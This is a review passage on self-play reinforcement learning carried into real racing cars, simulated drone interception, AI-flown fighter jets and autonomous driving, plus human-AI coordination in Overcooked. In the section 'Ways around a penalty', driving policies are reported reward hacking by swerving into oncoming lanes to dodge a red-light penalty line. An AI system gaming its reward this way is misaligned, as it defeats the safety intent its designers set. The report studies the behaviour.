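In 20 real races, the learned team faced two cars controlled by a planning program that predicted the other cars' movements and avoided collisions. The learned team won 92 per cent of races when it had the front starting position and 63 per cent when it did not. Over 20 races, these rates correspond to 11 wins out of 12 and 5 out of 8, or 16 overall. If the teams were evenly matched, the learned team would win 16 or more races in fewer than 1 in 100 such series. It won more often even though its cars were slightly slower alone, averaging 6.8 seconds per lap against 6.7 for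 the planner's cars.

When the learned cars raced as a team, the car behind slowed down to hold up both opponents while its teammate pulled away. Speed alone cannot explain this teamwork, so the car races are stronger evidence of transferred strategy than the drone races.

Some of the wins may have come from rough driving. The learned cars also pushed rivals out of the way and averaged one collision per car per race, compared with 0.25 for the planner's cars. The part of the policy that chose where to go received no penalty for collisions. A car programmed to avoid contact may have to give way to one that is not, and real racing rules would penalize some of these moves.

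Werner and colleagues ran another 20 races against learned cars that had trained without a shared team strategy. Their main team won every race it started in front and 80 per cent of those it started behind. The opponents averaged 7.6 seconds when driving alone, so speed could explain much of this result. On the real track, the cars sometimes swerved too far in response to cars that were not a threat. The researchers attribute this to delays and errors in the model of the car, so differences between simulated and real physics can cause bad reactions to opponents.

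### Catching a drone that learns to dodge

A racing drone can often ignore its rivals, but a drone trying to catch another has to predict where its target will go. Gavin and Bronz trained teams of three drones with hanging nets to catch a fourth. The target also learned, and all the drones could manoeuvre equally well.

They compared three ways of training the hunters. One group practised against a fixed script that steered the target away from them. Another practised against only the newest version of a target that was also learning. The third practised against the pool of old versions described earlier, in which harder opponents appear more often. The table gives the share of simulated attempts in which each group caught the target within ten seconds without a crash.

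| Hunters trained against | Scripted target | Target trained by newest-version self-play | Target trained with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted target | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Newest version only | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Pool of versions | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The hunters trained against a scripted target caught it in 65.2 per cent of attempts, but they caught the most agile target in only 3.5 per cent and crashed in 84 per cent. The simulator was the same in both tests, so the change of opponent alone caused the drop. The hunters trained against a pool of opponents did well against all three targets, including two kinds they had not trained against.

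The strategy also depended on how directly the policy controlled the drone. Most hunters set thrust and rotation rates themselves. Hunters trained with the same pool method but able to command only a speed and direction caught the most agile target in 17.7 per cent of attempts, instead of 88.4 per cent. Leaving thrust and rotation to a separate controller makes learning easier, but it can rule out the best tactics if they depend on moving at the drone's limits.

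Gavin and Bronz did not fly real drones. Real interceptors would also have to find their target and estimate its speed from noisy sensors. Sensing errors would matter most against an agile target, because the interceptors have to predict its next turn.

### Simulated dogfights

Researchers applied similar methods to air combat earlier. In 2019 and 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs for simulated dogfights between two F-16 fighters. In a dogfight, each pilot tries to get into position to fire at the other from close range.

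The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that the strongest opponent learned by fictitious self-play, fighting earlier versions of itself and facing the more skilled ones more often. Before the first event, APL gave the competing teams its opponents to train against.

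Heron Systems, a small defence contractor, won the final tournament of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL. It is less clear how Heron trained the program, so the score is not firm evidence for self-play. Lockheed Martin's program finished second and also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons school 5–0. Its developers' paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), emphasizes rewards written with expert knowledge and a policy that switches between three specialized policies, rather than self-play.

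The simulator modelled the flight of an F-16 in detail but simplified almost everything else about combat. As Pope and colleagues describe, each program received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without sensor errors. No bullets flew either. An aircraft took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its opponent's nose and inside a narrow cone two degrees across. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

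$$D=\frac{3000-d}{2500},$$

which is 1 at the closest range and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost when it had taken enough damage or flew below 1,000 feet.

These rules made head-on attacks attractive. If two fighters approach each other at a combined 1,500 feet per second, they cross the damage zone in about 1.7 seconds. A program that keeps its aim throughout does 2500/(2 × 1500), or about 0.83, units of damage. This is nearly as much as a full second of fire at the closest range, and the program does not have to get behind its opponent first. Keeping its aim requires the other aircraft's exact position, which the simulator provided.

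Heron's program won by firing at its opponents head-on. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered its own program, notes that fighter pilots do not typically use this difficult manoeuvre. It may be a tactic that people had overlooked, or a product of the simulation, since a real head-on attack risks a collision or a flight through the wreckage, and real sensors make the aim less certain. The trials could not show which explanation is correct. GTRI also says the human pilot was at a disadvantage, because pilots do not normally train in virtual reality.

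### Taking combat programs into the air

The trials were a preliminary step for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution. DeMay and colleagues describe its plan to move the programs from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-sized fighters. DARPA also wanted to measure how much pilots would trust the programs (DARPA, 2020).

The full-sized aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 it flew a practice dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). A pilot sat in the X-62A in case the program failed. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a digital test environment that came before the flights and lists EpiSci, Lockheed Martin and Shield AI among the companies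 involved.

The X-62A flight showed that a learned program could control a real fighter in close combat against a live pilot. Public accounts describe the flight as a milestone, but they do not give the score or make clear whether the program that flew had learned by self-play. Without this information, the flight cannot show whether strategy learned in self-play transferred to the real aircraft.

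The training method is clearer for the next major test. The German defence company Helsing (2025) describes its combat program Centaur as a product of self-play reinforcement learning. In May and June 2025, Centaur controlled a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, in three flights over the Baltic Sea. It had trained on simulated Gripen data, and the first flight took place less than six months after the initial idea.

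Centaur fought at long range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Positioning matters more than sharp turns at that distance, because a pilot has to get close enough for a good shot without giving the opponent a better one. In Defense News' *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025), executives from the two companies say Centaur recommended missile shots and avoided flight paths that could lead to a dangerous close fight.

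In these flights, Centaur worked with data from the Gripen's own sensors, whereas the AlphaDogfight simulator provided the exact state of both aircraft. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. Saab (2025) reports that the team changed the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the data that Centaur received from outside the aircraft. According to The War Zone, a radar aircraft helped both sides when that link was on. Centaur steered the Gripen but only told the pilot when to fire, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

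The flight test used real aircraft, real sensors and a human opponent, but the missiles were simulated, so whether a shot counted as a hit depended on assumptions about the missile and the target's defences. If training used the same assumptions, the flight test would not reveal errors in them.

Helsing claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" in controlling aircraft on complex missions. Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with it, told The War Zone that a pilot could no longer count on beating such a program. Neither company's announcement includes the number of engagements or who won them. It is also unclear how freely the Gripen D's pilot could manoeuvre, and an opponent on a planned route tests very little strategy.

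In November 2026, Saab announced that one of its own programs had controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios after training in simulation, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, relaying a FlightGlobal report, adds that the company first tests its programs in simulation under difficult conditions, including jamming. Dagens PS's *Saab* reports that the company describes a family of agents that use various techniques, but this description does not establish whether self-play is one of them. The reports describe what the aircraft did but give no combat results.

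Saab expects its agents to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Helsing has chosen Centaur for the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft it is developing with the sensor company Hensoldt. That aircraft will have no safety pilot on board to take over if Centaur meets an opponent its training did not prepare it for.

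## Driving: learning traffic without human drivers

Ordinary driving, unlike racing, is not a zero-sum game, because nearly everyone gains when nobody crashes. The equilibrium guarantee therefore does not cover it. A car also has to share the road with strangers who learned to drive in some other way. Most systems that learn to drive imitate recordings of human drivers, so they pick up human habits from the start. In self-play, copies of the policy make up the traffic, so it can learn without recordings. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tried this on a very large scale in a simulator called Gigaflow.

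### A world of boxes and lanes

The Gigaflow simulator represents every road user as a rectangle and roads as strips divided into lanes. It has no camera images, weather or buildings. Its eight maps contain 136 kilometres of lanes in total, and the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors the maps to make 128 variants. Up to 150 road users start at random places on a map and head for random destinations. When two rectangles touch, the simulator records a collision but does not calculate the effect on the cars.

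One neural network drives all of them. In training, it picks one of 12 combinations of changes to the car's forward and sideways acceleration every 0.3 seconds. It receives information about nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their destinations. Pedestrians and cyclists are small rectangles that move like cars. *SHRED* (2026) points out this simplification and trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists with separate rules of motion.

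If all the copies drove alike, the policy would learn to deal with only one kind of driver. The team therefore gave each driver different rewards. A driver earns 1 point for reaching a destination and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a red light. The simulator draws new weights for most of these rewards at the start of each episode. The reward for a collision at $v$ metres per second, for example, is

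$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,v),$$

with $\alpha$ anywhere between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the most cautious driver loses 4 points and the most reckless loses 1. The network receives its own driver's weights but not those of the others. The same network can therefore act as a careful driver, as one who runs red lights or, occasionally, as one who drives against the traffic, and each copy has to cope with all of them. The team also made up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

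The team ran 38,400 of these worlds at once on eight graphics processors. In less than ten days, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equal to about 9,500 years of driving. The team puts the cost at under 5 dollars per million kilometres, or less than 8,000 dollars for the whole run. Some skills took a lot of practice. When an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway into one, for instance, the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

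The trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and cars leaving the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States. But the test took place in the training simulator, with less random disturbance than in training, and every other driver was a copy of the policy set to drive cautiously. The result is strong evidence that the copies can share a road with each other, but it provides little evidence about how they would manage among people.

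### Tests in three other simulators

The team next ran the policy, without further training, in three simulators that other groups had built. CARLA is an artificial city with scripted hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. nuPlan and Waymax recreate short scenes from recordings of real traffic. In all three, the policy received the positions of other road users directly instead of finding them in camera images.

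| Test | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier system in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes, score out of 100 | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, a set of longer routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

A single policy beat all the earlier systems, which is impressive because they had been trained or designed for the particular test. The team examined every collision in the two simulators based on recordings. In nuPlan, there were 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine happened because a bad starting position or a sensor error placed something inside the car, four because a pedestrian on a fixed path walked into it, and two because another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, there were 187 in 44,097 scenes. The team blamed 104 on the other cars, 78 on scenes that began with a collision, and 5 on the policy.

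The Waymax results do not show that the policy is safer than a person. Replaying the human driver's own route gives a collision in 0.61 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for the policy, but each scene lasts only eight seconds, so the human figure would mean a crash about every 22 minutes of driving. Most of these "collisions" must be errors in the data. Even by the team's own count, the policy was at fault about once in 20 hours of Waymax driving, compared with one incident of any kind in 17.5 years of driving among its own copies. Waymax scenes may be harder than average driving, but the difference shows that testing a policy in its training simulator can overstate how safely it drives elsewhere.

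Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these as tests among human drivers, but in both simulators a formula controlled the speed of the other cars. In Waymax they followed the paths that real drivers had taken, and in nuPlan they followed the centre of the lane. The formula, called the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration to

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],$$

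where $a$ is its maximum acceleration, $v$ its speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ a safe distance. A car at half its desired speed with twice the safe distance ahead of it accelerates at 1 − 1/16 − 1/4, or about 69 per cent of the maximum. If the distance shrinks to the safe one, the car brakes gently. It responds only to what is ahead of it in its path, so it does not slow down to let someone in or work out that another driver is about to give way.

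Scores in rule-driven traffic can also understate how well humans drive. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, reports that replays of the original human drives score 93.5 on nuPlan when the other cars also replay their recordings, but only 80.3 when the other cars follow the formula. The score drops because a recording cannot react to cars that have changed their behaviour. Beating the replay in the second setting therefore doesn't show that a policy drives better than a human who can react to traffic.

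In a separate test of realism, Gigaflow's simulated drivers scored 0.62 for how closely they resembled recorded human drivers, about halfway between cars that never move (0.50) and the recorded drivers themselves (0.72). *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Some researchers try to reduce it by adding a little recorded human driving to the training.

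### An attempt to build a driver for Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach. Their group at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to put a self-play policy into a real car in Tartu. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across, among parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

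Sisask and colleagues trained two networks, one similar in design to Gigaflow's but with a memory of earlier moments, and the other a transformer. The networks scored 30 and 29 on the CARLA test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The team concludes that the policies still crash and leave the road too often for real traffic, and it has not yet run one in a car.

The first versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA. The training simulator carried out steering and acceleration commands directly, whereas CARLA's cars respond in a more complicated way, so the policies steered too much or too little. The team then multiplied each car's steering and acceleration in training by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. A command to steer by 10 degrees might produce anything from 9 to 11, so the policy had to correct its course based on how the car moved. This form of domain randomization worked because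 it varied the part of the simulation that was wrong, which was how cars respond to commands. Gigaflow varied similar factors but gave the network their values.

### Ways around a penalty

The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters a junction, and a car loses points for touching it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so some of the transformer's cars swerved into that lane, went around the line and entered the junction without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 16 per cent happened this way.

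Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a form of the incentive gap. More self-play does not fix it, since the simulator keeps rewarding the manoeuvre however long the training lasts. In the other 84 per cent of violations, the cars had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator does not.

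Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had to close another loophole, created by the way reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. In Gigaflow, a reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value for each 0.3-second step of delay. A driver who waits 60 seconds at a red light waits 200 steps, so a destination worth 1 point just beyond the light falls in value to about 0.82. Any driver whose penalty for running a red light is below 0.18 would therefore score higher by running it. Gigaflow draws this penalty evenly between 0 and 1, so nearly a fifth of drivers would benefit, including some who are meant to avoid running red lights. The team therefore limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, which reduces the loss from waiting to about 0.03. The policy still waited at much longer red lights in the tests. The team attributes this to the policy's reactive design, which responds to the current scene and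 does not track how long the driver has been waiting. As with the oversized football robots, training in an unrealistic simulation may have produced better behaviour than training in a realistic one.

The reward in the Tartu simulation did not cover stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from give-way signs, which are far more common in the city, and the team did not want cars to stop without a reason. As a result, CARLA recorded many stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations the team watched, there was nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14 per cent it created a dangerous situation.

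A further experiment tested whether the policy used these lines. The team set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide unless one gave way. The policy drove both cars and never crashed, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The two copies of the policy were settling who should go first in some other way. This works when both drivers are copies, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

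The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. In 64 scenes with someone waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39 per cent. When the pedestrian started walking anyway, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the person in 71 per cent and cut in front in 15 per cent. It was much better at turning from the correct lane, failing in only one of 128 scenes, though it often moved into the left-turn lane just one to three seconds before the turn. The policy may have learned this rule without a specific reward because turning from the wrong lane means cutting across other cars.

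The tests can encourage the wrong behaviour. nuPlan does not penalize running a red light. When the Xiaomi team added a red-light reward to its training, violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but the scores on all six of its nuPlan tests also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

### Explaining the gap between 29 and 93

CARLA scores each route by multiplying the share that the car completed by a factor that shrinks with every violation. Averaged over the test routes, the results were:

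| Policy | Route completed | Violation factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu, design similar to Gigaflow's | 56% | 0.60 | 30 |
| Tartu, transformer | 84% | 0.41 | 29 |
| Gigaflow | 97% | 0.95 | 93 |

Violations account for most of the transformer's shortfall. It would have scored roughly 80 (84 × 0.95) with Gigaflow's violation factor, but only about 40 with Gigaflow's completion rate and its own violation factor. Most of the violations were not crashes with other road users, which were about as rare for the transformer's cars as for Gigaflow's.

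This makes the reward design a strong candidate for the cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled red lights and the penalty for running them in much the same way, yet its cars hardly ever ran them, and nobody has explained why.

Differences in training maps may also explain the gap. Gigaflow's eight maps came from CARLA, so its "zero-shot" test there used roads that the policy had practised on in altered form. The Tartu policies had never driven on those roads. They sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn although there was room to continue, and the team suspects that such turns were unfamiliar. However, unfamiliar roads can't explain the difference in Waymax, where neither project had trained on the roads and the transformer collided in 2.20 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow.

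Policies generally drive much better when trained on a wider variety of maps. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies by self-play, without human data, on different numbers of maps, then tested them among replayed human traffic. The driving score rose from 0.31 with 10 maps to 0.87 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 50,000.

The Tartu networks were also about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, although larger networks made little difference in the team's early experiments. One trained on 630 years of driving and the other, a transformer, on 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. The transformer still matched the other Tartu network's score on the test routes, so the amount of practice alone does not decide the result. Because the two projects differ in all these ways, it is impossible to tell from their scores how much each difference contributed. Training the Tartu networks on CARLA's maps, with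 everything else unchanged, would at least isolate the effect of familiar roads.

Some of the failures were strategic, including standoffs that clearly illustrate the opponent gap. When a Tartu car tried to pass a stopped vehicle while another approached, both cars braked, and then neither moved. The policy apparently relied on the other driver to help resolve the situation, as a copy of itself might have done, but CARLA's rule-driven car did nothing.

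### From boxes to camera images

A real car gets its input from cameras and other sensors, not as a list of boxes. Self-play from realistic images is too slow, because the computer would have to render an image and run a large vision network on it for every car at every step. Two projects from 2026 instead train the policy to drive first and then to work from images.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) do this in three steps with a simulator called Gigapixel. They first train a teacher as in Gigaflow, using boxes and lanes. The teacher takes little compute to run, so it can train for 25 billion steps.

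In the second step, a student learns to drive from simple computer-drawn images, in which cars are plain blocks and lanes are flat strips. The student controls every car in the scene. At each moment the simulator makes a copy of the situation, the teacher drives on from there for a short time, and the student learns to plan the same path. If $s$ is a situation, the student minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{student}}}\left[L\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\text{image of }s),\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{boxes in }s)\big)\right],$$

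where $L$ measures the difference between the two plans. The important part is $d_{\text{student}}$, which means that the situations come from the student's own driving. If the student drifts towards the edge of the road, the teacher shows it how to get back, which a recording of good driving would rarely do. In a test with a small network, the student reached a given standard of driving in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from the same images.

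The last step replaces the drawn images with real ones. The team drew a matching simulated image for each real camera image. They then adjusted only the part of the network that handles vision, not the part that plans the driving, so that a real image produced the same internal signals as its drawn counterpart.

The team tested the self-play policy in HUGSIM, which builds realistic, movable camera views from recordings of real streets. The policy scored 38.5 out of 100. The same type of network scored 35.7 after imitating human drivers, and 38.1 after imitating them with extra simulated data. On NAVSIM-v2, another test based on real images, the self-play policy scored 50.1 and the two imitation-trained networks scored 48.3 and 54.7, respectively. Self-play was therefore competitive without human driving to copy, but not clearly better than the best imitation-trained network.

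The system kept its driving skill on real images only because the team matched its internal signals and left its planning part unchanged. In a simpler version of the system, the HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when the team skipped the matching, and to 15.8 when they also let the planning part change.

HUGSIM's hardest scenes include cars that try to hit the policy's car. In these scenes, the imitator trained without extra data scored 32.5 and the self-play policy scored 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitator tends to drive fast and so outruns these cars, whereas the self-play policy gives way and gets stuck. Across all scenes, the imitator's average speed at collision was 5.3 metres per second, and the self-play policy's was 2.0. The more cautious self-play policy may be better on a real road, despite its lower score.

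*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use drawn images. Its teacher learned by self-play over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, on maps of real cities but without any recorded traffic. The team then froze the driving part of the teacher's network and trained a vision part to supply the kind of signals the driving part had been trained on. This required about 51 hours of recordings that pair each camera image with a list of what is in the scene. The training did not use the human driver's route in those recordings.

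The vision part has two goals. Given an image, it should lead the frozen driving part to choose the same actions as the teacher would. It should also treat two scenes as alike when the teacher does. For a batch of $B$ scenes, the team calculates how similar each pair looks to the student, $S_{ij}$, and to the teacher, $\hat S_{ij}$, and minimizes

$$\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(S_{ij}-\hat S_{ij}\right)^2.$$

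The teacher represents the road with 64 numbers and the other vehicles with another 64, but most of the variation lies in 9 directions for the road and 13 for the vehicles. The comparison uses only these directions, so the student is not trained to copy noise.

On 88 HUGSIM scenes, the camera policy scored 0.490, compared with 0.520 for its teacher and 0.452 for the best published imitator in the comparison. These scores are not comparable with Gigapixel's, because Xiong and colleagues used different scenes and changed part of the scoring. Switching to cameras lowered the score by only 0.030 from that of the teacher, which received exact positions. Most of the missing points therefore come from the driving itself or from scenes that leave no good option.

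Neither method can teach what its simulation leaves out. Xiong and colleagues note that their policy never learned to use brake lights or hand signals, and that their simulator only partly supports traffic lights. Rowe and colleagues list debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting as omissions. Drivers often use such cues to predict what other drivers will do, so leaving them out affects strategy as well as vision.

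### One learning car or many

These results do not yet show that self-play was necessary, because a car can also learn by trial and error among recorded or rule-driven traffic. *DriveZero* compares training with and without self-play. Only one car in each scene learns in the main version, while in the self-play version the same policy also drives up to ten other vehicles.

Averaged over six nuPlan tests, the single learning car scored 93.01. The best self-play version scored 93.11, and three others scored between 92.24 and 92.40. The best version beat the single car on three tests and lost on the other three, so self-play gave no consistent gain. The comparison is not perfectly even, because self-play ran half as many scenes in total, though it could learn from several cars in each.

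The Xiaomi team points out that the other cars in nuPlan follow recordings or the Intelligent Driver Model, so the test hardly rewards skill at interacting with drivers who react. Gavin and Bronz's drone hunters, trained against scripted targets, had a weakness that showed only against targets that had learned to dodge. A driving test with only scripted traffic could miss a similar weakness.

Rowe and colleagues did find a benefit in their simpler system, where a student that controlled every car scored 33.2 on HUGSIM and one that controlled a single car scored 30.1. They attribute the gain to more varied encounters and to the extra data from having every car learn. The second reason is unrelated to strategy. However, the single-car student did slightly better in the second-hardest group of scenes.

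Comparing the full camera systems does not favour self-play either. The Xiaomi team trained a camera policy on the routes of its single-car teacher, and it scored 39.4 on HUGSIM, compared with Gigapixel's 38.5. With extra simulated scenes, it reached 46.6. This shows that a policy can do at least as well on this benchmark without self-play, but the two projects use different vision networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-play.

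### On real roads

The Xiaomi team nevertheless chose the self-play version for its real cars, because it expected interactions in training to be more natural if the policy controlled the traffic than if the traffic followed rules or recordings. It trained this version on scenes from the company's own driving logs, varied the simulation widely and added the errors of the cars' real sensors. In the car, separate software detects other road users, maps the lanes and passes this information to the policy.

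*DriveZero* reports that the policy has driven a small fleet in real traffic, and a demonstration video shows it controlling a car on a crowded city street. This is the only real-road test among the driving projects described here. It shows that a policy trained with self-play can control a car among people, but *DriveZero* does not give the distance driven, the number of collisions or how often a person had to take over. It also does not compare the self-play and single-car versions on the road, where self-play should help most if the team's reasoning is right.

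Crashes are too rare for a small fleet to measure their rate directly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes less often than that, a company would need to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without such a crash. Gigaflow simulates that distance in about 20 minutes. On the road, counting how often a safety driver has to take over would be a quicker but rougher way to compare two policies.

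## Playing with people: conventions that self-play does not find

A convention is one of several ways to coordinate that would work equally well, as long as everyone follows the same one. Drivers, for example, keep to the right in Estonia and to the left in Britain. Self-play can settle on a convention, but nothing in the training shows which one people use.

### A perfect score on the wrong side

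MacQueen and Wright's matching game also describes two cars that meet on a narrow road without markings. Each driver earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing if they block each other.

A policy that keeps left with probability $p$ gets past an oncoming copy of itself with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where the cars pass half the time. If chance pushes $p$ up to 0.6 early in training, the probability of passing rises to 0.52, and further increases in $p$ keep raising it until the policy always keeps left and always passes its copies. That policy would also pass every driver in Britain, where people keep left, but none in Estonia, where they keep right.

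A driver who meets the same person repeatedly could adapt. Suppose half of people always keep left, half always keep right, and a driver meets one of them ten times. We can compare a policy that always keeps left with one that starts at random and then copies the other person's last choice.

| Policy | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep left | 10 | 5 |
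| Copy the other driver's last choice | 5 | 9.5 |

The copying policy does badly with itself because two copiers who start on different sides both switch at every meeting. Self-play would therefore favour the policy that does much worse with people.

Longer training does not solve this, because two cooperating copies that have found one good solution have no incentive to look for another. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with zero-sum games, where each player keeps earning rewards for finding new ways to beat the other.

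Mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a competitive agent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 because its opponent blunders. A cooperative agent plans for 8 and gets 1, the worst possible result, because its partner makes the same kind of blunder.

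### Cooking with copies and with people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both earn 20 points per soup. The researchers used five kitchens, including one where the cooks walk round a ring and block each other unless they go in the same direction.

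The team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split them into two halves. It used each half to train an imitator, a network that predicts what a person would do next. One imitator served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a person in tests.

Self-play agents scored very highly when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the stand-in, they scored far lower and struggled even to match an imitator paired with it. The stand-in's poor play explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that same stand-in scored much higher. Agents trained with the other imitator came closer to that higher score than the self-play agents did.

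Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated stand-in could not do. The team excluded games in which people did nothing or toyed with the agent. When those games were included, the advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed statistical significance.

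The failures looked like the road example. In the ring kitchen, self-play agents usually relied on everyone walking in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept bumping into a human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while the person filled the other.

A human model helps only if it is accurate enough. The team also tried a planning program that calculated its best moves from a model of its partner. The program did well with an exact model of the stand-in, but got stuck in loops with the other imitator's model.

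### Practising with varied partners

Recording people takes time, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to prepare agents for human partners without human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* calls this method Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn from this pool.

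Because the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them. On the narrow road, with a pool of equal numbers of left-keepers and right-keepers, the copying policy would score 9.5 points out of 10 and the always-left policy only 5. Training would now favour the policy that is better with people.

The less skilled partners turned out to be essential. The table gives the number of soups delivered per simulated game, averaged over five kitchens.

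| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both agents had practised with 32 separately trained partners, so a lack of different conventions cannot explain the gap. People pause and make mistakes, and an agent trained only with experts has never had to deal with this. Adding more partners helped less, raising deliveries with the imitator from 8.4 with 4 partners to 10.6 with 32 and only 10.8 with 128.

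In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent or with an agent trained alongside a model that imitates human players. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to both, although the preference over the imitator-trained agent was only just statistically significant. An agent can therefore sometimes learn to cooperate with people without recordings of human play.

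The pool still has to contain something like what the person will do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) addresses this by training partners whose conventions are deliberately incompatible. The paper found that the ordinary self-play convention suited people in only about half of the situations where their conventions called for different moves. In the ring kitchen, people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner, which no other agent in the study achieved.

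An agent trained only with partners that pursue the same reward may also never learn to work with a person who wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more steps than onion soup. Every partner in the pool therefore learns to make onion soup, and the agent disrupts the plan of a person who wants tomato. Adding partners that make onion soup in different ways does not solve this problem.

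### Varying the kitchen as well

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent that had to work in any kitchen might need general ways of cooperating, so even self-play might teach it something useful for working with people.

Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens. They trained one agent by self-play for 3 billion steps across these kitchens, without a pool of partners. Because the layout keeps changing, a habit such as "go to the third square from the left" doesn't help the agent, but getting out of a partner's way is useful in almost every kitchen.

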